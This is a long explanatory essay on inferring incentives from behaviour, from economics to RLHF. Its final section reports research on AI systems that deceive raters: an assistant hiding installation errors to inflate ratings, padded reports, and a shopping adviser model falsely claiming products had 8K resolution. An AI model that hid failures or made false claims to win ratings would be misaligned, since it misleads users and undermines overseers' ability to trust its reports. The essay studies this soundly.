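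Computer scientists reached the same formula while trying to change rewards without changing behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a programmer adds rewards to help a machine learn a task. They showed that the added reward does not change behaviour if it is the difference between a function's value at the next state and its value at the current one. This function is called a potential. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the difference as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ the potential, so *h* is −Φ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves behaviour unchanged.

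Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change to the rewards could alter the best behaviour, unless the programmer knows more about the task. If a robot gains 10 points for leaving a room and loses none for entering it, the robot may learn to go in and out all day. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing every change in rewards that preserves the best behaviour in a particular task.

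### Which predictions survive

Economists often infer payoffs in order to predict the effect of a policy, and they don't need to know which account is right if all the accounts imply the same prediction. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki proved that the predictions are the same when the policy adds a known amount to a payoff. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that they generally differ when the policy changes a payoff by a percentage.

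Entry subsidies show the difference. Suppose trade is so bad this period that a firm would make a one-off loss by staying open. It could leave now and return next period, but it would have to pay the entry cost again. A subsidy for entrants makes this more attractive. The table gives the largest one-off loss that the firm would accept before leaving, if it expects no others:

| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
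|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 15 off the entry cost | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half off the entry cost | 12 | 7.5 | 3 |

The fixed subsidy has the same effect in all three accounts, but the effect of the half-price subsidy depends on which account is true, because it is worth 10 in account A, 15 in B and 20 in C. If B is true, an economist who sets the fixed cost to zero will wrongly predict that a loss of 5 would drive the firm out. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors found the same error in a larger simulated market, where setting fixed costs to zero exaggerated how often firms would enter and leave under a proportional subsidy.

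Predictions about removing an option also remain valid, such as what patients would do if they could not see a doctor in the first days of an illness. Predictions about giving one group another group's payoffs usually don't, and neither, in general, do predictions about a change in how states evolve. Suppose that from now on, every firm in the market has a 50% chance of losing its premises before the next period, without compensation. In account A, a firm already in the market stays, because it earns 3 a period and would get nothing for leaving. In account B, it could sell up for 10 today. If it waits, it earns 4 and has a 50% chance of selling for 10 next period, which is worth 4.5 today. The total of 8.5 is less than 10, so it leaves at once.

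Such errors can reverse the sign of a prediction. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated shops that must own land, and asked what would happen if average land prices were 10% lower. At any given price today, firms would expect lower prices in future. Firms outside the market would have more reason to wait, and open shops would have more reason to sell before their land lost value. Firms should therefore be less likely to enter or stay at any given price, although more would enter overall because land would be cheaper on average. A researcher who had set the exit value to zero would wrongly predict that firms would be more likely to enter or stay at any given price. At the original average price, the predicted chance of entry rose by about 2 percentage points when it should have fallen.

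Kalouptsidi and her co-authors studied the problem using data on American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch between uses. An earlier study had set some of the switching costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors added land sale prices, which measure *V* directly. In the shop example, a buyer would pay 30 for an open shop in account A, 40 in B and 50 in C, so the price from a single sale could show which account is correct.

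The land prices contradicted the earlier study's assumptions. Both versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertiliser, and some had opposite signs. Using the resale prices also requires assuming that the land market values fields as their owners do.

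### Changing the environment and changing the rival

If the accounts imply different behaviour after a change in how states evolve, an economist can tell the accounts apart by observing firms before and after the change. In the example, firms that stay after the new risk to their premises fit account A, and firms that sell up fit B or C. Computer scientists have similarly reduced the ambiguity by combining an agent's behaviour across several tasks.

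Rivals also make payoffs harder to infer. Suppose an airline earns 10 on a route when its rival is absent and nothing when its rival is present. If the rival is present half the time, the airline expects to earn 5, the same as on a route that pays 5 whether or not the rival is there. To tell the two cases apart, an economist needs to observe a market where the rival behaves differently. If the rival is present 80% of the time in another market, the airline expects to earn 2 there in the first case and still 5 in the second.

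Liu and Lin's September 2026 preprint, *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, shows that variation in the rival's behaviour and variation in how states evolve generally cannot replace each other. If states evolve by the same rules, the *h* ambiguity remains however much the rival's behaviour varies, because the same change in payoffs still cancels over time. Variation in those rules still leaves the economist with only averages over what the rival does. Both methods assume that the firm's own payoffs are the same in all the situations compared.

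The smallest example has two states, two actions for the player and two for the rival, so the player has eight payoffs. Nobody can recover a constant added to all eight, so an economist can learn at most seven independent facts about them. If states evolve by only one set of rules, the economist can learn at most six of the seven, however many rival strategies she observes. With two sets of rules and three rival strategies, she can learn all seven.

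Observing a player against two rival strategies is not enough to infer the player's payoffs, even though the rival has only two actions. A payoff can depend on the rival's action and still have the same average in both states under each strategy. If it also doesn't depend on the player's own action, it gives the player no reason to prefer any action or state, so it doesn't affect behaviour under either strategy. Under a suitable third strategy, the average differs between the two states.

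The requirements grow quickly with the number of rivals. If a firm's payoff can depend in any way on which of five rivals are active, the economist needs to see at least 33 combinations of rival strategies. Seven can be enough if each rival adds or subtracts its own amount and there are enough states. In that case, a single set of rules for how states evolve can also be enough.

These counts show only what could be learned from unlimited data. Rival strategies of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% count as three, but they are so similar that almost any sampling error would hide the differences. Liu and Lin calculate that if rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, an economist needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival equally well, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly.

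Liu and Lin showed how serious this problem can be using American Airlines' decisions about which routes to serve between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. Their data covered 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these combinations, so the data included few examples of how American behaved without it. They grouped the routes by period and distance to look for differences in Southwest's behaviour. In three of the five ways they divided the data, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

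In their main version, the data could in principle determine 42 of 48 independent features of American's payoffs, but the most precisely estimated feature that depended on Southwest had a 95% confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide (one logit unit is a difference of one in log odds). American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units, slightly less than the distance between a 1% and a 99% chance of serving a route. By a rough calculation, narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information.

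American may care a great deal about Southwest, but showing this from these records would require stronger assumptions. Liu and Lin present the exercise as a check on the data, not an estimate of Southwest's effect. Their groups of routes may also differ in profitability, which would violate the assumption of constant payoffs and weaken the evidence further.

### Cooperation between selfish players

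The future can also affect today's choice through the other players' reactions, even if nothing else about the situation changes. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 every period, with no known end. Each cares only about their own payoffs, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever.

A player who always cooperates gets 3 every period. A player who defects gets 4 once and then 2 for ever. Cooperating is at least as good if

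3/(1 − β) ≥ 4 + 2β/(1 − β), so β ≥ 1/2

At β = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 22. The threat is credible because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both expect defection.

Years of mutual cooperation are therefore no evidence of altruism. Two players who dislike inequality enough would also cooperate, even in a single round. Two selfish players might cooperate over many rounds because they fear retaliation, and if the threat works, an observer never sees anyone carry it out. These selfish players could also defect in every period, since that is an equilibrium at any β, so their defection would not show that they were impatient.

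The conclusion depends on how patient the observer thinks the players are. At β = 0.4, cooperating for ever is worth 5 and defecting about 5.3, so an observer who was sure of β and saw the players cooperate could rule out that they were selfish and understood the game. An observer who underestimated β would think players were kind when they were cooperating for their own long-run gain.

Changing the rules can help an observer infer payoffs. If the players know which round is the last, selfish players who reason by backward induction defect from the start. They defect in the last round because no one can punish them afterward. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, the threat of it can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Players who cooperate anyway may care about each other, or may not have thought that far ahead.

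### Inferring changes of intention

Experiments with public goods games show how hard it is to interpret such behaviour. In each round, every member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared project. With four players, each euro contributed might pay 40 cents to every member, so the group receives 1.60 euros in total but the contributor loses 60 cents. Selfish players who know when the game will end should contribute nothing, but average contributions start well above zero and tend to fall over the rounds. Researchers still disagree about how much of these contributions comes from concern for others and how much from confusion about the game.

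*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants. Earlier studies had sorted people into types such as free riders and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. In several of those studies, about a sixth to a third of participants fitted no type, and researchers labelled them "confused" or "other".

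Hausladen and her co-authors first clustered participants by the shape of their contributions over time. Their method can match people whose contributions rise and fall in the same way but in different rounds, which is useful because each playing group has its own history. They then fitted a model to each cluster. The model assumes that in each round a person has either a cooperative or a defecting intention, each with its own reward function, and may switch between rounds. They classified 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who often reversed their intentions.

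These intentions are part of the model, which is fitted to people's contributions and the average contributions of the rest of their group. They are not observed directly. The model may describe the ups and downs well, but a person with one steady aim could produce a similar record. Someone who always wants to match the others will contribute less after becoming pessimistic about them, and more when that pessimism fades. Another person might hold back for a round to see how the group reacts, or choose partly at random.

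The strategy method could help to separate a change of intention from a change of belief. Participants state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, so their answers don't depend on what they expect the others to do. Researchers could ask for this schedule before and after a round in which the model infers a switch. The schedule should change if the person's intention changed, but stay the same if only their expectations did.

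Researchers could also run the method on simulated players whose aims never change but who make mistakes or revise their beliefs. If it classified many of them as Switchers, the 21.4% figure would be hard to interpret.

Hausladen and her co-authors conclude that patience can keep cooperation going, because a Switcher who defects often returns to cooperating. An experiment could test this by choosing at random whether a partner waits or retaliates after a defection. If waiting restored cooperation more often, patience would be sound advice even if the participants' intentions had never changed.

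## How inferred incentives compare with known ones

Researchers can check an inferred payoff only if they know the true one from another source. In laboratory experiments, they know it because they set it. In a few industries, company accounts or engineering records show what production costs. In these cases, researchers can infer payoffs from behaviour alone and compare them with the true ones.

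### Setting payoffs with money

In 1976 Vernon Smith described the induced-value method, the usual way to control payoffs in experiments. Suppose an experimenter promises to pay a buyer 25 dollars for a token. The token is then worth 25 dollars to any buyer who wants money, regardless of whether they like the token itself, and a buyer who gets it for 20 dollars keeps the other 5.

Smith later listed the conditions this requires. Subjects must always want more money, and their earnings must depend on what they do, so a flat fee for turning up is not enough. The money must also outweigh anything else they care about during the experiment, such as boredom or the effort of thinking, a condition Smith called dominance. He added privacy, which means subjects know only their own earnings, because people who can compare earnings may start to care about the comparison.

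Social motives prevent experimenters from setting incentives with money alone when subjects can see and affect what others earn. In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down money violates dominance, the condition that payment outweighs other motives. Privacy, the condition that subjects know only their own payoffs, is impossible if the responder knows the total and can work out the proposer's share. Money is a better guide to payoffs in a large anonymous market, where a trader seldom knows what anyone else is earning.

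Even subjects who care only about their own money may differ in how they feel about risk. Paying them in chances of winning a prize, as Friedman and Ward did, solves this problem in theory, but many auction experiments pay cash instead.

### Auctions with assigned values

In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003) used induced values to test the methods economists apply to real auctions. Their data came from first-price auctions that Dyer, Kagel and Levin had run with 18 MBA students in Houston. Each student received a random value between 0 and 30 dollars and submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six. A coin toss then decided which auction size was used.

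Bajari and Hortaçsu inferred the students' values from the bids alone, using four models of behaviour:

- Risk-neutral equilibrium: bidders care about expected money and know how the others bid.
- Risk-averse equilibrium: bidders also know how the others bid, but dislike risk.
- Learning: bidders estimate their chance of winning from earlier bids, which the experimenters wrote on a blackboard.
- Quantal response: bidders make random errors.

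They also tried a version of the risk-neutral model in which bidders differ from one another and take account of those differences. The table shows one of their measures of the gap between the estimated and true distributions of values, where zero would be a perfect match:

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, identical bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Risk-neutral, differing bidders | 0.031 | 0.053 |
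| Risk-averse | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Quantal response | 0.118 | 0.105 |

The simplest model did badly with three bidders because the students bid more than it predicts. In a risk-neutral equilibrium they would have bid 67% of their value against two rivals and 83% against five. They actually bid a little over 80% and about 87%. With three bidders, a student with a value of 24 dollars who bids 81% of it bids about 19.40. If everyone else bids the same share, the formula for converting bids to values multiplies each bid by 1.5, which gives this student a value of about 29 dollars. Using the bid itself as the value would have been at least as accurate. With six bidders, the same student bids 87%, or about 20.90, the formula multiplies the bid by 1.2, and the inferred value is 25 dollars.

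Bidding this way cost the students an average of only 36 cents of expected profit per auction with three bidders, and 5 cents with six, compared with the equilibrium bid. A mistake that costs a bidder little can therefore still make the inferred value wrong by a fifth.

The risk-averse model came closest on this measure, but only with a risk-aversion coefficient taken from earlier experiments. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried to estimate each student's coefficient from the bids, many were above 1 and one was above 4. In their formula, a coefficient above 1 means that the student bid more than the item was worth, which no student did. They therefore set every coefficient to 0.5, a typical figure in the earlier experiments. This is equivalent to valuing a gain at its square root, and it reduces the multipliers in the example to 1.25 and 1.1, so the inferred values are about 24 and 23 dollars.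 An economist studying a real auction may have no experimental figure to use.

It is also unclear whether the students disliked risk. When Bajari and Hortaçsu used the true values to measure risk aversion, one student's bids implied a coefficient of 0.51 in auctions with three bidders and 0.04 in auctions with six, a difference that a fixed attitude to risk cannot explain.

Bajari and Hortaçsu discovered "quite by accident" that allowing bidders to differ improved the risk-neutral model's results with three bidders, though it made them slightly worse with six. The improvement is surprising because the experimenters had drawn everyone's values from the same distribution. One possible reason is that some students enjoyed winning. For one student, the estimated values were 1.23 times the assigned ones. If that student did enjoy winning, the estimated values may have been right and the assigned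 ones wrong, because dominance had failed.

Bajari and Hortaçsu said in their working paper that they would probably choose the model with differing bidders, because it did not need a borrowed coefficient. In the abstract of the version published in 2005, they instead named the risk-averse model as the one that gave reasonable estimates.

Models that assumed less rational bidders did worse overall. The learning model underestimated values with three bidders and overestimated them with six. The quantal response model estimated that values ran from about 2 to 38 dollars with three bidders and from 8 to 31 with six, when the true range was 0 to 30. A low bid almost never wins against five rivals, so in the model, a bidder with a value of 1 dollar is nearly indifferent between bidding nothing and bidding 10. A wide range of values could therefore explain the same bid. The students did not bid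 that carelessly, and none bid above their value even when it would have cost almost nothing.

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, repeated the exercise with auctions designed to make bidders unequal. In the experiment they drew on, three students first bid separately, each with a value between 0 and 18.75 dollars. Two of them then became partners and bid using the higher of their values, while the third kept the same value and faced stronger competition. Because most values stayed the same while the competition changed, Chernomaz and Yoshimoto could estimate the students' attitudes to risk instead of borrowing an estimate.

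They too found that assuming risk neutrality inflates the estimated values. When they used a flexible model of risk aversion, they found no statistically significant difference between the estimated values and the true ones. This is weaker than showing that the values were equal, particularly in a small sample.

### Colluding when the model says otherwise

Auction bidders make one decision at a time. Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, tested methods for inferring payoffs from firms that enter and leave a market over time. Pairs of subjects played firms that started in the market together. Whenever both were in, each chose a low or a high quantity. In the version with the most to gain from collusion, the points were:

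| Own quantity | Rival chooses low | Rival chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 5 |
| High | 70 | 10 |

Each firm then decided whether to be in the market next period. A firm that left received a random payment for its assets, and a firm that returned paid a fixed fee plus a random amount.

Salz and Vespa used the subjects' entry and exit decisions to estimate how much a firm gains by producing more, how much a rival's output hurts it, and the fixed cost of entry. They gave the estimator the correct discount factor and the correct distribution of the random payments. They also assumed that firms respond only to who is currently in the market and ignore how rivals behaved in the past. This assumption, known as Markov perfection, rules out collusion because firms that ignore a rival's past behaviour cannot punish it.

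If the subjects colluded, the estimates should be wrong in a predictable way. In this version, firms that don't collude should stay in the market 46% of the time when alone and 36% when they have a rival. Firms that always choose low quantities should stay 52% of the time when alone and 51% with a rival, because sharing the market costs them little. An economist who had ruled out collusion would then conclude that a rival's output barely affects profits, and would underestimate how many firms would leave if a regulator later broke up the collusion.

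In simulations where firms colluded throughout, the estimates were strongly biased. The problem was much smaller with real subjects. Salz and Vespa estimated payoffs from one version of the game, used them to predict behaviour in another, and compared the predictions with how subjects played it. They also ran versions in which subjects could not choose quantities, to separate errors due to collusion from other errors. In most cases, collusion made the predictions only modestly worse.

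This happened because the subjects were bad at colluding. When there was a lot to gain, many chose low quantities at first, but cooperation usually broke down quickly and play then resembled the equilibrium the estimator had assumed. The subjects could not talk to each other. Members of real cartels often do, and their cooperation may last longer, so the result is less reassuring for industries where firms communicate.

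Subjects also entered and left the market less often than they would have in equilibrium, whether or not they could collude. In the published version, Salz and Vespa report that this inertia can lead to large prediction errors. An economist who assumed the inertia was optimal would probably overestimate the cost of entry, since a high cost would discourage firms from entering a market, or leaving one they might want to rejoin. The experimenters knew the true cost, so they could recognise the inertia as a departure from equilibrium.

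### Sugar refiners and their margins

Researchers seldom know the true payoffs in a real market, but sugar refining in the eastern United States around 1900 was simple enough that they can get close. Each pound of refined sugar took 1.075 pounds of raw sugar, and trade journals recorded both prices. Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, used refiners' testimony and government audits to estimate the other costs at 26 cents per hundred pounds. At average prices, a hundred pounds of refined sugar sold for 4.03 dollars and cost about 3.81 dollars to make.

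Economists often summarise how firms compete with a conduct parameter, θ:

θ = (price − marginal cost) / price × elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. θ is 0 under perfect competition, where the price equals marginal cost, and 1 for a monopolist. If *n* identical firms each choose how much to produce, θ is 1/*n*. Using the known costs, Genesove and Mullin calculated an average θ of about 0.10 between 1890 and 1914, the value for ten such firms. The industry had an average of six firms, and the largest had 63% of the market, so an economist who looked only at market shares would have expected much less competition.

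Genesove and Mullin then estimated θ as if they didn't know the costs, using the fruit-canning season. Canners need sugar in the summer whatever it costs, so demand becomes less sensitive to price. With straight-line demand, they estimated that the price at which sales would fall to zero rose by 2.09 dollars. A monopolist would have passed on half of that, raising its price by just over a dollar, while perfectly competitive firms would not have raised theirs at all. The refiners raised their price by about 8 cents, after allowing for the price of raw sugar. In the model the increase should be

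θ/(1 + θ) × 2.09

which gives a θ of 0.04.

Genesove and Mullin consider this estimate close to the direct measure of 0.10, which is reasonable on a scale from 0 to 1, and either number rules out monopoly. But the estimate is less than half the direct measure and was not statistically distinguishable from perfect competition. The method also overestimated the refiners' other costs, at 47 cents instead of 26. When Genesove and Mullin supplied the correct amount of raw sugar per pound, the cost estimate fell to 39 cents.

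Economists often assume a form of competition instead of estimating it. Assuming perfect competition and the correct amount of raw sugar gave other costs of 48 cents, because the whole profit margin was then counted as cost. Assuming monopoly gave much worse estimates. It could explain such low prices only if other costs were zero and each pound of refined sugar took just 0.53 pounds of raw sugar. That is physically impossible, because raw sugar was only 96% pure, so each pound of refined sugar needed at least 1.04 pounds of it. An economist who knew this could have rejected the monopoly model without seeing any accounts.

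The estimate of θ was too low because the refiners' conduct changed with the seasons. The method assumes that the strength of competition is unrelated to the canning season, but the direct measure of θ was 0.16 in the spring and 0.08 in the summer. The economist Kenneth Corts had warned that this could happen when firms collude over time, because their ability to collude may depend on current demand. The error was small in absolute terms, but Corts expected larger ones where firms have more market power.

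The direct measure is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the other costs. If those were 16 cents, the lowest figure the evidence supports, θ would be 0.15. Both measures use the same demand estimates, so an error in those could affect both without showing up in the comparison.

Genesove and Mullin also tested the models on an event they had left out of the estimation. In the third quarter of 1897, during the Cuban Revolution, no Cuban sugar reached the United States. Raw sugar cost 68 cents more than a year earlier, and refined sugar cost 70 cents more. The perfect competition model predicted a rise of 69 cents in the refined price, and the monopoly model predicted 18. Correcting the amount of raw sugar used in refining raised the monopoly prediction to 37 cents, so accurate cost data improved the prediction even when the model of competition was wrong.

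### Electricity sellers who bid too steeply

The main doubt in the sugar study was how strongly the firms competed, but in electricity markets it is also unclear whether firms maximise profit at all. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied the Texas spot market, where firms submit hourly schedules of how much power they will supply at each price. They had detailed data on each firm's costs, so they could work out the most profitable bids and compare them with the actual ones.

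Firms with a lot at stake bid close to the profit-maximising schedule, but smaller firms bid far too steeply, demanding a much higher price for each extra unit of power. In the working paper, Hortaçsu and Puller found that the cost of adjusting output, limits on transmission lines and collusion could not explain this. Over time, the smaller firms' bids moved closer to the profit-maximising schedule.

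An economist who had only the bids would have misjudged the small firms' costs. Suppose a firm has already sold 100 megawatt-hours under contract, can produce more or less at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour, and loses 10 megawatt-hours of sales to rivals for each dollar it adds to its price. Its most profitable markup over cost, in dollars, is the number of megawatt-hours it sells beyond the contract divided by 10. For 20 megawatt-hours beyond the contract, it should bid 32 dollars. If it bids 80 instead, an economist who assumes the bid is optimal will subtract the markup of 2 and infer a cost of 78 dollars rather than 30.

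The economist instead underestimates the firm's cost when the firm produces less than it has sold and buys the rest from the market. To cut its output by 20, the firm should offer to pay 28 dollars. If it offers only 10, the economist will infer a cost of 12. The firm would seem to have cheap power up to its contracted amount and very expensive power beyond it. A regulator might conclude that the firm needed new plants, when its existing ones could have supplied more at 30 dollars.

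With the costs known, the same bids show that the firm was passing up profit. Preparing good bids takes skilled staff, and a small firm may earn too little from the spot market to pay for them. If so, its bids could be a sensible response to a cost that fuel and plant data don't include. Hortaçsu and Puller concluded that the size of the payoff affects how willing and able firms are to take part in complex markets.

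Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, estimated how sophisticated each firm was. They used a cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players reason through more steps about their rivals than others do. From bids alone, an economist usually could not tell an unsophisticated firm from one with unusual costs. Because Hortaçsu and colleagues knew the costs, they could infer how the firms were reasoning. They found that departures from equilibrium bidding raised the cost of producing electricity.

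### Do firms care about their rivals' profits?

All these studies assume that firms want profit for themselves. But large investment funds often own shares in several competing firms, and such a fund loses if one of its firms takes customers from another by cutting prices. If managers act for these shareholders, each firm may instead maximise

own profit + κ × rival's profit

The weight κ is zero for a firm that ignores its rival and 1 for a firm that cares about both equally. Economists usually calculate it from shareholdings. If managers give each shareholder influence in proportion to their stake, then

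κ = Σ(stake in own firm × stake in rival) / Σ(stake in own firm)²

where each sum runs over all the shareholders. Suppose a fund owns 10% of two cereal makers and a founder owns another 20% of the first, while all other stakes are tiny. The first firm's κ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. If the founder sells to thousands of small investors, κ jumps to 1 even though the fund hasn't bought a share. The formula treats the fund as the only shareholder whose wishes count, which may exaggerate its influence.

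Economists cannot infer κ, the weight a firm puts on its rival's profit, from prices alone. Suppose a box of cereal sells for 3 dollars, and a firm that cares only about its own profit would add a markup of 1 dollar to its cost, so the implied cost is 2 dollars. Now suppose a quarter of the customers the firm loses after a price rise go to its rival, which earns 1.20 dollars on each box. With a κ of 0.5, the firm adds another 0.5 × 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.15 dollars to its markup, so the same price implies a cost of 1.85 dollars.

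To choose between these explanations, economists look for something that would change the markup but not the cost of making cereal. Suppose a change in shareholders raises κ from 0 to 0.5 and the price stays at 3 dollars. If κ affects how the firm sets its price, production costs must have fallen by 15 cents just as the shares changed hands. Assuming that the firm cares only about its own profit explains the unchanged price without that coincidence.

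Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson used this idea in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021). They estimated demand from supermarket sales data, worked out the costs each theory implied, and tested which theory's costs were less related to things that should affect only markups. They calculated that common ownership would raise prices substantially if firms acted on it, but found the data fitted ordinary profit maximisation better.

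Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reached the opposite conclusion about airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They found that fares rose on routes where common ownership increased, even when the increase came from a merger between two large fund managers. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They traced the relationship with fares to the airlines' market shares, which the usual measure of common ownership on a route combines with shareholdings. Many things that affect fares also affect market shares, so the relationship would not show that shareholders had any influence.

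Funds could also weaken competition even if managers don't care about rivals. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, found that managers' pay depends less on their own firm's performance in industries with more common ownership. Managers with weaker incentives may put less effort into cutting costs and competing.

The cereal result is weaker evidence than the auction or sugar results because nobody knows the firms' true κ and the test depends on demand estimates. The test also compares particular values of κ, so it is stronger evidence against the full effect that the shareholding formula predicts than against a small effect.

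### When the inference was accurate

In the studies with known payoffs, estimates tended to be more accurate where competition was strong, as in auctions with six bidders. This is partly because strong competition keeps bids close to values and prices close to costs, so even a poor model gives estimates that are close to the truth. A model that succeeds in such a market may therefore be inaccurate in one with a few powerful firms.

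Outside information also helped. A borrowed figure for risk aversion improved the auction estimates, and knowing how much raw sugar the refiners used improved the estimates of their other costs. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto similarly improved their estimates by observing the same bidders, mostly with the same values, in two kinds of auction.

The worst errors came from attributing imperfect play to unusual payoffs. Economists can mistake inertia for a high entry cost, and steep electricity bids for a sign of expensive power plants. Allowing for imperfect play did not reliably prevent these errors. In the auctions, the learning and quantal response models were less accurate than a model of fully rational, risk-averse bidders. In Texas, researchers could measure how firms' bids differed from the best bids because they already knew the firms' costs, which economists usually want to infer.

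## What this means for AI training objectives

AI developers infer people's preferences from their choices, then train systems on the result. Afterwards, the developers or outside auditors may try to infer a system's objective from its behaviour. They seldom have anything like the sugar refiners' accounts to check their answers against, unless researchers have deliberately given the system a particular objective.

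### From comparisons to a reward

The main method for making chatbots behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. The standard model of a rater's choice is

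P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), the same formula as in the logit version of quantal response equilibrium with precision fixed at 1. A careless rater's choices therefore look the same as those of a rater who cares little about the difference between A and B. As before, choosing A 73% of the time implies that r(A) − r(B) is 1, and choosing it 88% of the time implies that it is 2.

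The result also depends on who the raters are. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, in 2022. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They wrote the raters' instructions, and one of their selection criteria counted against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The raters therefore agreed with each other partly because of how OpenAI had chosen them.

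### How a false belief becomes a reward

Raters often can't see everything a system has done. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) added the rater's beliefs to the formula. In their model, raters compare the values they expect, given what they can see. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages.

Suppose a working installation is worth 4 to the rater and a failed one is worth 0. Two attempts both fail. In the first, the log shows the error. In the second, the assistant has hidden the error, so the rater sees a clean log and thinks there is a 75% chance that the installation worked. The rater expects 0 from the first attempt and 0.75 × 4 = 3 from the second, so prefers the second 95% of the time. A rater who knew that both had failed would choose each half the time.

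| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, error shown | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, error hidden | Clean log | 0 | 3 |
| Worked | Clean log | 4 | 3 |

The developers would have recorded the same choices from a rater who knew about the failure but valued a clean log at 3. The reward model therefore treats a mistaken belief as a preference. An assistant trained on this reward earns no more for making the installation work than for hiding the error. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the 95% more precise.

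Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up some true value to make a good impression. Suppose the installation has worked, and the assistant adds a long report proving it, which takes up user time worth 0.5. The true value falls from 4 to 3.5, but the learned reward rises from 3 to 3.5 because the rater is now sure the installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a system that maximises the learned reward but not the true one must show at least one of these faults.

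Developers who knew the rater's belief could correct for it. Knowing that the rater was 75% sure, they would divide 3 by 0.75 and conclude that the difference between a working installation and a failed one is 4. If they wrongly thought the rater was only 50% sure, they would get 6. Lang and colleagues found cases in which comparisons leave the reward ambiguous even when developers know the rater's belief.

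Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observed a similar problem in small language models that advised shoppers. Only the model could see each product's features. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper required. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, and buying nothing scored 0. When they trained a model on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. In one example, the model told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

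Another model then simulated what the shopper bought and how it turned out before the rater gave a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the true score. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the adviser's claims cannot influence it. Most of the raters were themselves simulated by a language model, although an experiment with human participants also favoured the method. The result supports asking people for ratings after they have seen the consequences.

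### Answers with no preference behind them

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often lack the preferences that the logistic model assumes they are reporting. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other research has found that people form preferences on the spot, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters can usually tell a clearly better answer from a worse one, but they are more doubtful about judgements of harm or political neutrality.

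They tested this on two existing collections of ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters are included, but not that the remaining raters were right. Inconsistent raters may hold different views, in which case removing them discards opinions along with noise.

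Random answers distort a learned reward even if they favour neither side. Suppose attentive raters would prefer A 88% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 2. If a quarter of answers are coin tosses, the recorded share is 79% and the inferred difference is only 1.3. Shrinking every difference by the same proportion would matter little. But if raters guess mainly on questions about harm and answer questions about style carefully, the reward will give style too much weight.

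Developers can detect when raters are guessing by repeating some questions and rewording others, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. But repetition won't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

### When an ambiguous reward is good enough

Several reward functions can fit raters' choices equally well, even when the raters have stable preferences and correct beliefs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when this ambiguity matters. It is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit lead to the same result. Potential shaping, for instance, is harmless if developers only want to find the best behaviour in the environment where they learned the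 reward.

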